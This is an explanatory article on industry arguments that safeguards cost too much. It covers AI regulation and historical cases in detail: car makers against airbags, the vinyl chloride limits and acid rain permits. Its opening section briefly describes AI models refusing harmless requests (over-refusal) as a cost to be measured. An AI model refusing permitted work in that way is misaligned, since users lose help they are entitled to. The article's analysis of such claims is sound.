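# Cost-of-safety arguments in the AI industry and their influence on regulation

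## What cost-of-safety arguments claim and how to test them

A cost-of-safety argument is a claim that a company or a government should drop, weaken or delay a safeguard because it costs too much. In artificial intelligence (AI), a safeguard is any measure meant to make a system safer, such as training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, a filter that checks its answers, or a legal requirement that its developer test it and report the results. Software developers, companies that sell AI products, trade associations and some academics make such arguments about both individual products and laws. A widely quoted example is the Center for Data Innovation's 2021 estimate that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

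A total like that combines several claims, as do many arguments that contain no figure. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends judge-made law against new AI statutes and argues that technology-specific laws "entrench incumbents, suppress experimentation" and replace durable principles with brittle rules. Dickinson adds that early rules can lock in immature designs and push innovation towards less regulated fields. Some of these claims could be true of a given law while others are false. A reporting duty might cost a large developer almost nothing and still deter a start-up, while a filter might be expensive to run without making the product worse.

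### Five separate claims

Developers often complain that safeguards make the product worse. A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal), or safety training may make it less capable at ordinary work. The alignment tax is researchers' term for the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safe. The clean test is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the safeguard. Lower scores on ordinary work or more refusals of harmless requests with the safeguard would confirm the claim, while no difference beyond chance would refute it for those tasks. Comparing two different models shows little about the safeguard's effect, because the models also differ in size and training data. A forum complaint shows that one user met a refusal, but not how often refusals happen.

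A separate claim is that safeguards cost money to run. A guardrail, meaning a filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model runs, uses computing power and delays each request. To test the claim, a developer can measure the added cost and delay per request and compare them with the cost and response time without the guardrail. The claim holds if the filter accounts for a large part of the serving cost and fails if it adds only a fraction of a per cent, regardless of how well the filter works.

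Compliance cost is whatever a firm spends to meet a legal requirement, including on staff, documents, tests and audits. Arguments about legislation usually focus on the cost of documentation. Researchers could measure compliance cost from the time sheets and auditors' invoices of firms under the rule, and compare it with the same firms' records from before the rule to see how much was new. The claim that a rule adds cost is much weaker if customers or insurers had already demanded the same documents.

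Another claim is that rules keep small firms out of the market. It rests on fixed costs: a €100,000 audit takes a tenth of the revenue of a firm with sales of €1 million, but a hundredth of one per cent for a firm with sales of €1 billion. Evidence for the claim would be fewer new firms, or more closures among small ones, than in a similar market without the rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: US drug approval, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Peltzman argues that a rule may do good on balance and still reduce competition. Exemptions can reverse this effect, though, so a law's thresholds matter as much as its duties.

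The last claim is that safeguards give foreign rivals an advantage. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes how American politics frames AI as a winner-takes-all race, so that caution can look unpatriotic. The claim holds only if rivals escape the rule and the cost is large enough to shift sales or investment. A law that binds everyone who sells in a market also burdens foreign sellers there. The claim would be supported if investment moved abroad, or customers switched to a foreign supplier, after the rule took effect and for reasons traceable to it. Access to chips, electricity and capital also affects this competition, so this is the hardest of the five claims to prove or refute.

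### Which cost, and compared with what

Even an honest figure for compliance can mislead if it includes work that firms would have done anyway. The part that a rule really adds is the incremental cost, and a simple formula gives it:

incremental cost = systems covered × cost per system × share of the work not already done

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law covers 200 AI systems. Each needs €50,000 of work in the first year: €30,000 to set up tests and records, which is a one-off, and €20,000 for upkeep, which recurs every year. Developers already do 60 per cent of both kinds of work for their own reasons, so 40 per cent is new. The incremental cost in the first year is 200 × €50,000 × 0.4, or €4 million. The same law also yields these figures:

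| What the figure describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, first year | 200 × €50,000 | €10 million |
| Incremental cost, first year | 200 × €50,000 × 0.4 | €4 million |
| Incremental cost, each later year | 200 × €20,000 × 0.4 | €1.6 million |
| Incremental cost over five years | €4 million + 4 × €1.6 million | €10.4 million |
| Total cost over five years | 200 × €30,000 + 5 × 200 × €20,000 | €26 million |

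An opponent of the law could quote €26 million and a supporter €1.6 million, and neither would have the arithmetic wrong.

The share of work not already done is usually the weakest number in the formula, because it depends on what firms would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared government agencies' forecasts with later measurements for 25 mostly environmental and workplace rules, all but three of them American. They stress that even the later measurements rest on a guess about what firms would have done anyway. In cotton mills, for example, much of the dust control required by a workplace rule was a by-product of modernisation. Errors can also cancel out. In one of their hypothetical cases, a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, but 200 plants spend $100,000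 each. The forecast total of $20 million is correct even though the forecast for each plant was twice the actual figure.

Ex ante estimates are made before a rule takes effect and ex post measurements afterwards, and the two can differ widely. When American officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene, they relied on an estimate that a limit of 0.5 parts per million would require destroying at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers adapted and destroyed three. One case proves little about forecasts in general, but in the published version of their study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found that agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 of 28 rules and underestimated them for only 3. These were government forecasts, not industry ones.

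Evidence gathered after a rule takes effect has problems too. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, covers studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, but only a few of those studies offer evidence on a rule's total cost. Low spending may also mean that firms didn't comply. According to Harrington and colleagues, American industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens mainly because compliance was incomplete, which also reduced the benefit to the public.

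A private cost falls on the firm, while a social cost is what society gives up. Either can be larger. A fee that a developer pays to a regulator is a private cost, but most of it is a transfer rather than a social cost. In economy-wide models that Harrington and colleagues cite, however, the long-run social cost of regulation is 30 to 50 per cent higher than what firms spend directly, because higher prices in one industry change what others buy and make. Adding up agencies' estimates rule by rule probably also understates the total national cost, because many rules and effects are never priced, as the Congressional Research Service's *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations* explains.

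None of these figures can show that a rule costs too much unless it is compared with the rule's benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* examined an estimate by the economists Crain and Crain, who left out benefits even where the information was readily available. They explained that the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which commissioned the work, had not asked for them. In its reports to Congress, the White House budget office has generally estimated that the benefits of regulation exceed the costs. The benefit of regulating AI is often a harm that did not happen, which is harder to measure than money spent on compliance, so any debate that relies on numbers alone gives too much weight to costs.

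### Why firms may overstate costs, and why they may be right

Firms know their own operations better than any regulator, and agencies depend on them for much of the data behind official cost estimates. A firm that expects to lose from a rule has a reason to supply figures from the high end of the range, since regulators may respond by weakening or delaying the rule, and each year of delay saves the firm a year of compliance costs. Firms can also overstate costs honestly, because they seldom look hard for cheaper ways to comply until they have to.

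Delay also makes cost forecasts harder to test. If an industry warns of ruin, wins a postponement, finds a cheap method in the meantime and then complies at little expense, critics will say that it exaggerated. But Harrington and colleagues argue that the forecast may have been about right for the date originally proposed. Delay doesn't always lower costs, either. An American vehicle inspection programme ran far behind its 1992 deadline and still cost much more than officials had predicted. Official estimates also tend to omit managers' lost time and interruptions to production, which outsiders don't see. Researchers disagree widely about the size of these hidden costs. One study of the steel industry that Harrington and colleagues cite found that the full cost could reach 12 times the reported spending, while another, covering 11 industries, put it at 0.8 times, meaning that savings elsewhere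 more than offset the hidden costs.

Some firms want to be regulated. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his account, an industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to obtain subsidies, fixed prices, curbs on substitute products or, best of all, control over who may enter the market. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The industry gains enough to organise, while voters rarely notice because each loses only a little. Small firms can benefit too. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent.

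The theory explains less than Stigler hoped. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that businesses often fight costly rules and lose, and that Stigler's data also fit a public-interest explanation. Stigler had found stricter limits on truck weights where railways ran shorter hauls, and took this as a sign that railways had lobbied against a competitor. But short hauls may also indicate a dense population, where heavy trucks are more dangerous.

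Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show when a large firm can profit from a measure that also raises its own costs. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals who follow its price. If a product standard raises the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm profits, even at its old level of output, if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if the standard adds €1 to the large firm's cost per unit and €4 to its rivals', and the price rises by €2, the large firm earns €1 more on every unit it sells. The price rises further when customers have few alternatives. DuPont may be a real example. Harrington and colleagues suggest that it accepted the phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs partly because it held patents on promising substitutes. Such a firm has a motive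 to understate what a rule will cost, so a market leader's support doesn't prove that the rule is cheap for everyone else.

Arguments against a safety rule are seldom only about money. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three objections that opponents of reform have raised since the French Revolution. Perversity is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses, futility that it will change nothing, and jeopardy that it will endanger something valuable already won. All three occur in AI debates. The warning that strict rules will drive developers to laxer jurisdictions, and so increase the danger, is a perversity argument. The claim that law can never keep pace with the technology is a futility argument. Most cost-of-safety arguments are jeopardy arguments. According to the blog Waggish, Hirschman defines jeopardy as the claim that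 "the cost of the proposed change or reform is too high" because it threatens an earlier achievement. In AI, that achievement is usually innovation or a national lead.

An argument that fits one of these types may still be right. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) accepts that evidence sometimes supports all three objections but finds that they are often speculation. Hirschman also criticised reformers, advising them in an essay for The American Prospect to take the objections seriously, to stop threatening disaster if a reform fails, and to admit that good aims can conflict. Advocates of AI safety who insist that safeguards never slow anything down are denying such a conflict.

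### How to tell whether an argument changed a law

A cost argument's accuracy does not show whether it influenced regulation, so influence needs separate evidence. The nearest academic model is the test for regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often from motive alone. They ask for a statement of the public interest that critics could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. Their standard covers the weakening of rules, which they call corrosive capture, as well as the barriers to entry that Stigler described. Influence is a weaker claim than capture, because lawmakers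 who soften a bill in response to an accurate cost estimate may have served the public.

If officials repeat a claim, that is one sign it influenced them. A minister who quotes an industry figure, or a governor whose veto message uses a trade group's wording, has at least heard the argument. General talk of "burdens" is weaker evidence, because politicians can use that language without hearing it from a lobbyist. Even an exact quotation may only have been added to justify a decision already made.

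Evidence that an argument influenced a rule is stronger if the text changed in the way the people making the argument asked. Researchers can check this by comparing the industry's written requests with successive drafts and looking for close matches, such as the same exemption, threshold or new deadline. Harrington and colleagues describe a study that took a similar approach to the EPA's water pollution guidelines between 1972 and 1978. Industry sent most of the comments and nearly all the detailed ones, and as the drafts advanced, the agency loosened the limits and raised its cost estimates.

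That may have been influence, but the remaining test is whether another cause explains the change equally well. The conventional wisdom in Washington is that agencies propose strict rules expecting to soften them later, partly to make firms reveal what compliance really costs. Rules also change because the White House objects or because an agency's own analysts find better data. For AI laws, other possible causes include a change of government, pressure from a trading partner, fear of a court challenge and technical standards that are not ready in time. If one of these would have produced the same text on the same date, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the industry asked for the change and got it.

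## Car makers against seat belts and airbags

American car makers opposed federal rules on seat belts and airbags, on and off, from 1966 to 1991. Few disputes over the cost of safety are as well documented. The evidence includes the companies' price forecasts, a tape of two executives lobbying a president, and later measurements of what the equipment cost. Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005) is detailed but not neutral. Albaum sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which backed the study, and was an officer of an insurer that supported airbag rules.

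### The 1966 law and the first belt rule

In 1956 Ford built its marketing around safety, with seat belts and padded dashboards as options. Buyers ordered far more belts than Ford had planned for. But Chevrolet outsold Ford, and many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Meanwhile, researchers were showing that most serious injuries come from a "second collision", when the occupant hits the inside of the car. Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966, and Congress took up a bill to set federal safety standards for new cars.

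The companies offered voluntary standards instead. Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, complained about time and feasibility rather than price. He raised the short deadline with President Johnson in a call on 3 June 1966 (LBJ Library, *Telephone conversation # 10211, sound recording, LBJ and Henry Ford II*). *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 Quotes*, a collection from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site, quotes him calling many of the first standards "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible" and warning that the company might have to close down. The industry's position weakened when General Motors (GM) admitted hiring private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had attacked its cars. Both houses passed the bill unanimously.

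Ford did not close, and although new car sales fell by 5.5 per cent in 1967, they rose by 15.8 per cent in 1968, when the belt standard took effect. The warning may still have had some effect, since Nader complained that the first standards merely reflected what the manufacturers wanted. The belt rule also added little cost. Lap belts had been standard in front seats since January 1964, so the main addition was a shoulder belt for the two outer front seats. GM challenged even that addition, with crash films in which unbelted rear passengers flew forward into the heads of people held by shoulder belts. Volvo had fitted such belts since 1959, and its study of 28,000 Swedish crashes found no deaths below 60 mph among people wearing them, but deaths at speeds as low as 12 mph among those who weren't.

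### The airbag rule and the Nixon tape

Only about a fifth of Americans wore their lap belts. William Haddon, a public health doctor and the first head of what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), therefore preferred passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The airbag was the leading candidate. A sensor detects the crash and releases gas into a folded bag, which must fill in about 40 milliseconds, before the occupant hits the interior. In November 1970 NHTSA ordered passive restraints for the front seats of all new cars from July 1973, a date it soon moved to August.

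Most manufacturers replied that the rule was premature. GM, the most willing, offered to make airbags standard on its 1975 models, while Chrysler said it could not meet the deadline and did not know when it could.

On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, took their case to President Nixon, who was secretly recording his Oval Office meetings. According to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*, archivists later transcribed the conversation under a court order in a lawsuit against GM. In the transcript on PBS's *Rollover* website, Nixon opens by describing his views as "extremely pro-business" and safety problems as "greatly exaggerated". Henry Ford predicted that the Pinto, then priced at $1,919, would cost about 50 per cent more within three years, mostly because of federal requirements. Iacocca told the president that "safety has really killed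 all of our business". He put the safety equipment already in each car at $150 and expected it to reach about $400 with airbags. He called shoulder harnesses and headrests "complete wastes of money" and said customers wrote in about repairs and never about safety.

Both men also warned about Japanese competition. Iacocca contrasted Japanese wages of $1.50 an hour with more than $7 in Detroit. Ford conceded that foreign firms would have to meet the same rules, so their advantage came from wages, not the regulation, although a higher price might still have pushed some buyers towards cheaper imports. The Pinto forecast was never tested, because the airbag requirement didn't take effect on time and consumer prices rose by 11 per cent in 1974 alone.

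White House papers in Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) show that three days after the meeting, John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, telephoned the transportation secretary, John Volpe, and told him that the president wanted the order suspended. His reasons were that the companies had shown airbags were a bad idea and that the industry's leaders were "basically our friends". A staff memo of the same day gave the Department of Transportation's own estimates that airbags would cost $100 a car at first and $150 to $200 by 1975, and would save 600 lives in the first year and 5,500 in the tenth.

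Volpe objected but complied. After talks with the manufacturers, the government postponed the passive requirement to August 1975. Until then, companies could fit an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants have buckled up. The executives privately called the terms "very reasonable" but, according to a memo that Albaum quotes, planned to say in public, "for political purposes", that they would have preferred a later date.

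This is much stronger evidence of influence than a final text that matches an industry request. There were other pressures, since every manufacturer had asked for more time and NHTSA accepted that the 1973 date would cause severe financial hardship. But the president ordered the rule suspended straight after the meeting, over the objections of the responsible secretary. It is less clear how much the cost argument counted by itself, because Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon had him arrange for an aide to ask the companies for a political contribution.

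### A disliked device and an airbag few people bought

Most American manufacturers also sued. In December 1972 a federal appeals court rejected their main argument, that the rule was unlawful because airbags weren't ready, and ruled that NHTSA could require technology that was not yet fully developed. But the court also found the crash-test dummy too poorly specified to give repeatable results and sent the rule back to NHTSA, which gave the companies more time.

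The interlock was introduced on the 1974 models. An Insurance Institute survey found 44 per cent of drivers in interlock cars wearing both lap and shoulder belts, against 8 per cent in cars with only a buzzer and light. Drivers hated the interlock, and many had it disconnected. Ford had promoted the idea, but GM and Chrysler had opposed it as unreliable. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment that would have banned the interlock and guaranteed belts as an alternative to any passive restraint. The amendment's sponsor, Louis Wyman, objected to charging buyers another $200 to $300 a car for airbags, which was the car makers' estimate. The final law banned the interlock and gave Congress 60 days to reject any future rule that required more than belts.

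GM sold airbags as an option on some large models between 1974 and 1976. It had the capacity to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags but sold about 10,000. Dealers partly blamed the price of $225 to $315, and the oil crisis had also cut demand for large cars. The results of surveys on what buyers wanted depended heavily on who ran them. Chrysler showed 270 couples a list with many drawbacks of airbags and few of belts, and 3 per cent preferred airbags. About half of the participants preferred airbags in an earlier GM study, which the company did not release at the time.

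Car insurers became the car makers' main organised opponents. They also had a financial interest, but theirs was in reducing crash injuries, because they paid for them and state regulators were pressing them to hold down premiums. Allstate bought cars with airbags for its own fleet, offered owners of such cars a 30 per cent discount on injury cover and advertised the story of a couple who had survived a high-speed collision. By 1974 insurers representing most of the market supported a passive restraint rule.

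### Withdrawal, revival and mandate

The Carter administration issued a new passive restraint standard in 1977, and the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981, before it took effect. The insurer State Farm sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was "arbitrary and capricious" because officials had not considered simply requiring airbags. The court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost", a passage quoted in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004).

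In July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required passive restraints in 10 per cent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models, but let companies use automatic seat belts, which were cheaper than airbags. She gave cost as one reason for allowing them, judging airbags "unlikely to be as cost effective". She also promised to drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population made belt use compulsory by April 1989, and the car makers campaigned for such laws.

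Competition between car makers then brought about much of the airbag adoption that regulators had sought. Mercedes-Benz had offered an airbag on some 1984 models for $800 to $900, made it the centre of its safety advertising and was reportedly earning money on it by 1989. Chrysler, which Iacocca now ran, chose to make airbags standard equipment. Detroit's three big companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In the 1990 model year, a third of American makers' cars had airbags, against 6 per cent of Japanese cars. Iacocca had feared that airbags would help Japanese makers, but they were briefly a selling point for American cars, until the Japanese caught up two years later.

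Buyers had also come to care more about safety. Fewer than one in ten ranked it as a car's most important quality in the 1980s, compared with about a third in the 1990s. Some chose airbags because they disliked automatic belts. Abeles and colleagues think that concern for safety increased demand for airbags, and that seeing airbags in showrooms and advertisements strengthened that concern. In December 1991, Congress required airbags in all cars by September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. By then, the market had made their spread almost certain. Insurers and the courts had preserved the existing rule before Congress acted, and without a rule few companies would have had a reason to build airbags in quantity.

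### What airbags were supposed to cost and what they cost

The University of California, Davis study by Abeles and colleagues, written for the California Air Resources Board, compares forecasts made between 1976 and 1982 with later "teardown" studies, in which engineers took airbag systems apart and priced every component at a given production volume. The figures below are prices to the buyer in 2002 dollars. Most of the forecasts omit the number of seats covered.

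| Source and date | Units produced | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, Ford, 1976 | Not given | $768 |
| Forecast, GM, 1976 | Not given | $586 |
| Forecast, Ford, 1982 | 200,000 | $1,476 |
| Forecast, Ford, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $419 |
| Forecast, GM, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $344 |
| Forecast, NHTSA, 1982 | Nearly all cars | $200 |
| Teardown, Ford Tempo, driver's airbag, 1988 | 25,000 | $1,233 |
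| Teardown, Ford Tempo, driver's airbag, 1988 | 350,000 | $390 |
| Teardown, Ford Crown Victoria, driver's airbag, 1992 | 300,000 | $251 |
| Teardown, Ford Taurus, driver's airbag, 2000 | 250,000 | About $180 |
| Teardown, Ford Taurus, both front airbags, 2000 | 250,000 | About $330 |

The industry forecasts listed in the study averaged $1,032, about three times the eventual price of two front airbags. Forecasts from government, insurers and other supporters averaged $474, which was also too high. Most of the gap came from assumptions about production volume. GM and Ford each sold more than a million cars a year in the United States, but their highest estimates assumed a few hundred thousand airbags or fewer. When they assumed airbags in nearly every car, their estimates were close to the actual price. Markups also widened the gap. According to an internal government memo from 1979, headed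 "Outrageous Air Bag Costs", the companies multiplied their own costs by 2.6 to 2.8 in the low-volume estimates, while NHTSA normally used about 2.

Abeles and colleagues conclude that the industry's overestimates were sometimes intentional. But car makers had a reason to assume low volumes. As long as a rule also allowed cheaper automatic belts, few cars would have airbags, and each airbag would be expensive. The Tempo figures show that airbags made in small production runs did cost three times as much.

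In a 1971 newspaper advertisement, Ford had put the cost at $100 for the front seats and another $100 for the rear, which was lower than most of its later figures. NHTSA replied that the true cost would be half Ford's estimate. In 2002 prices, Ford's front-seat figure is roughly $440 and NHTSA's is $220. Measured against the Taurus, Ford's figure was about a third too high and NHTSA's about a third too low.

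Higher output explains much of the fall in airbag costs. About 220,000 of the 10 million cars sold in the 1988 model year had a driver's airbag, and ten years later every new car had two. Suppliers told Congress in 1979 that raising output from 13,000 units to 100,000 would cut the cost of a driver's airbag and inflator by 62 per cent. Redesign also reduced costs. Most 1990 systems used three or four electromechanical crash sensors, while half of the 1998 systems needed only one electronic sensor, which cost a few dollars to make. A representative of the supplier Takata estimated that the combined cost of the bag, inflator and cover fell from over $200 to under $50 in fifteen years. Car makers were also powerful customers and kept pressing suppliers for lower prices.

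Engineers often summarise such learning with an experience curve:

cost per unit = A × (number of units produced)^b

Here A is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that sets how fast costs fall. Abeles and colleagues estimated b at about −0.2 for airbags, so each doubling of output cut the unit cost by around 13 per cent. They had few data points and offered the curve only as an illustration. They found that airbag costs had almost no effect on car sales, even though the companies passed most of the expense on to buyers.

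### Where the companies had a point

Car makers warned early that airbags could kill children. In 1969 GM told regulators about a test in which an airbag threw back a dummy the size of a six-year-old with lethal force, and the following year Ford reported that airbags posed a similar danger to a standing child. GM's engineers had announced a promising redesign by 1972, but after airbags became common in the 1990s, some killed infants, children and small women in low-speed crashes. The companies then joined insurers in urging parents to put children in the back seat, and helped develop standards for less dangerous airbags.

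The car makers were also right that belts, when worn, protected people well for little money. The Australian state of Victoria made belt use compulsory in 1970. Use in its metropolitan areas reached 75 per cent, and deaths among vehicle occupants there fell by 24 per cent in the first nine months. At least twelve American state legislatures had considered similar bills by the end of their 1972 sessions, but none had passed one.

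NHTSA forecast the benefits of airbags less accurately than their costs. In 1974 it predicted that airbags combined with lap belts would prevent 15,600 deaths a year once every car had them. By August 2003 it estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives in total. Only a little over half of vehicles on the road had two front airbags by then, and nearly every state had a belt law, which left fewer unbelted people for airbags to save. Even so, Abeles and colleagues judge that the agency overstated the benefits by more than it understated the costs.

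Economists disagree about how many lives the safety rules as a whole have saved. Annual road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1972 and 1973 to about 45,000 a year in the next three years, partly because of the new 55 mph speed limit. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that regulation had not lowered the death rate, because people in safer cars drove less carefully and put pedestrians at greater risk. Robert Crandall and John Graham later found some signs of riskier driving, but estimated that the rules had still prevented many more deaths than the riskier driving caused.

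## Vinyl chloride, acid rain and the record of cost predictions

Campaigners who say that industry exaggerates the cost of safety often cite the 1974 US limit on vinyl chloride in workplaces and the 1990 US acid rain programme. The forecasts for both were mostly too high. But some came from the government's consultants, and the most dramatic, a loss of two million jobs, was not a forecast of what would happen if companies complied with the rule. Researchers who have compared forecasts with outcomes across dozens of rules also report a more mixed record.

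### Vinyl chloride and the two million jobs

Vinyl chloride is a gas that chemical plants turn into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In January 1974 federal health officials learned that three workers from a B.F. Goodrich plant in Kentucky had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Within days, a study funded by the chemical industry found the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. In May, OSHA proposed a permanent limit of "no detectable level", which in practice meant about 1 ppm.

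The Society of the Plastics Industry, a trade association, replied that plants could not operate under such a limit. It paid the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to estimate the economic damage, and the firm produced the figure of 1.7 to 2.2 million lost jobs. According to the August 1974 trade article *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, the firm had assumed that every PVC resin plant in the country would shut down immediately, with almost no substitutes in the first year. The firm used an input-output model, which traces how a shortage in one industry cuts production in the industries that buy from it. Construction and car making would have suffered most. The plants that made vinyl chloride and PVC employed only about 6,500 people, according to Clark (1975) in the appeals court ruling on the limit, *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety &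 Health Administration*.

Arthur D. Little had therefore estimated the effects of losing PVC altogether, rather than the cost of cleaning up the plants. Companies soon left that condition out of their claims. When OSHA issued the final rule in October, Firestone said it would "throw 2 million jobs down the drain", as quoted in *It's an Outrage* (Lincoln, 2013), written for the campaign group Public Citizen. A representative of Hooker Chemical had already testified that the company could not keep its plants running under the proposal, and predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project. The mistake was to assume that the limit would close the industry. The shutdown didn't happen, so the two million figure was never tested.

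Even OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, doubted that plants could reach 1 ppm. The firm, which OSHA hired during the hearings, relied partly on surveys of the industry. It warned that PVC plants would face serious engineering uncertainty, or outright infeasibility, below an average of 10 to 15 ppm. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from 7.41 cents a pound to 7.69 cents if producers had to reach an average of 2 to 5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents, a 72 per cent increase, if they had to reach the no-detectable level.

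OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm anyway, but as an average over eight hours, with peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes. This was looser than the original proposal, because keeping every reading below 1 ppm would have required a much lower average. In the preamble to its *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), OSHA accepted that vinyl chloride and PVC plants could not reach 1 ppm for every job in the near future, but expected them to do so "in time" for most jobs. Until then, plants could stay open above 1 ppm if they installed whatever engineering controls were feasible and supplied respirators where those controls fell short. The industry, which had asked for an average of 10 ppm from October 1976, sued. The appeals court upheld the rule and criticised the companies for "continued procrastination" in protecting workers.

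Plants met the limit largely by keeping the gas inside the equipment. Workers had been climbing into reactors to clean them until new technology let companies end the practice, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*. Plants also sealed leaks, improved ventilation and mechanised other dangerous tasks. Some vinyl chloride never reacts when a plant makes PVC, and it escapes later when other factories heat the plastic. Within a year of the rule, a company had commercialised a "stripping" process to remove this leftover gas, which improved resin production while reducing exposure. Goodrich announced a new process in August 1975 and advertised that it would use raw materials more efficiently. In September 1976 the magazine Chemical Week ran the headline "PVC Rolls Out of Jeopardy, Into Jubilation".

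Forecasts of the yearly cost came from OSHA's side rather than from the companies. According to Harrington and colleagues, OSHA's consultant predicted that limits looser than 1 ppm would cost around $100 million a year. Researchers at the Wharton business school later estimated that the 1 ppm limit cost about $20 million a year, a fifth of the forecast for the weaker rule. A consultant to OSHA had also predicted a total cost of $1 billion for the 1 ppm limit, but the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, later put actual spending at $228 million to $278 million. Prices rose, but not by enough to make up the difference. In 1997 the Centers for Disease Control reported that new cases of the cancer had almost disappeared among PVC workers.

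### Acid rain, permits and cheap coal

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to reduce these emissions in two phases, the first starting in 1995 and a stricter one covering more plants in 2000. Utilities warned of higher bills and less reliable electricity. Edward Addison, president of the utility Southern Company, told a House subcommittee that the proposed law would cost customers $5.5 billion a year at first and $7.1 billion a year by 2000. Addison took the figures from a study by the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation*.

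Actual spending was far lower. Harrington and colleagues cite two measurements for 1995, $726 million from a survey and $832 million from a statistical study. The utilities' first estimate was about seven times as high, but it was for a bill still before Congress. For the later years, Pew Charitable Trusts compared the $7.1 billion forecast with a cost of $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion a year, citing a 2003 report by the White House budget office. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, had published the same range as an updated estimate in 1997, before the second phase began. Pew's "actual" cost may therefore be another forecast, though from a source with no reason to understate the programme's cost.

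Government forecasts did better. The consulting firm ICF predicted in 1990 that the first phase would cost $450 million to $860 million a year, and both measurements for 1995 fall within that range. It also predicted that the second phase would cost $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year by 2010, which now looks too high because later estimates ranged from $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion.

The programme's supporters also often compared early industry estimates, which ran as high as $1,500 for each ton of sulphur dioxide removed, with the price of a permit to emit a ton, which was about $150 by the late 1990s. The economist Dallas Burtraw argued that the right comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of around $125, which makes the forecast twice the actual price rather than ten times.

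Tradable permits account for part of the saving. The law capped total emissions rather than telling each plant how much to cut, and it issued permits, called allowances, that plants could use, sell or save for later. In an invented example, one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $400. If the second plant buys a permit from the first for $200, the first removes the extra ton and makes a $100 profit, while the second saves $200. Total emissions stay the same, but removing that ton costs $100 instead of $400. A plant that found a cheap way to cut emissions could therefore profit from cutting more than it needed to.

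Burning low-sulphur coal was often the cheapest way to cut sulphur emissions. Such coal from the western United States had been expensive to carry east until deregulation of the railways made transport much cheaper. Engineers had also assumed that older boilers could take only about 5 per cent low-sulphur coal in their mix, but trials at some plants raised the share to 40 per cent. Competition from this coal pushed the makers of scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust gases, to improve their product. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 per cent of the sulphur, but the devices typically removed about 95 per cent.

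It is hard to say how much permits and cheap coal each saved, because a law requiring a scrubber at every plant would have prevented utilities from switching to cheaper coal instead. But rail deregulation was independent of the law and would have reduced pollution without it. Burtraw estimated that forecasters had missed about two million tons of reductions that rail deregulation and other outside causes would have produced anyway, so the programme was cheap partly because fewer further reductions were needed.

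### What the systematic reviews found

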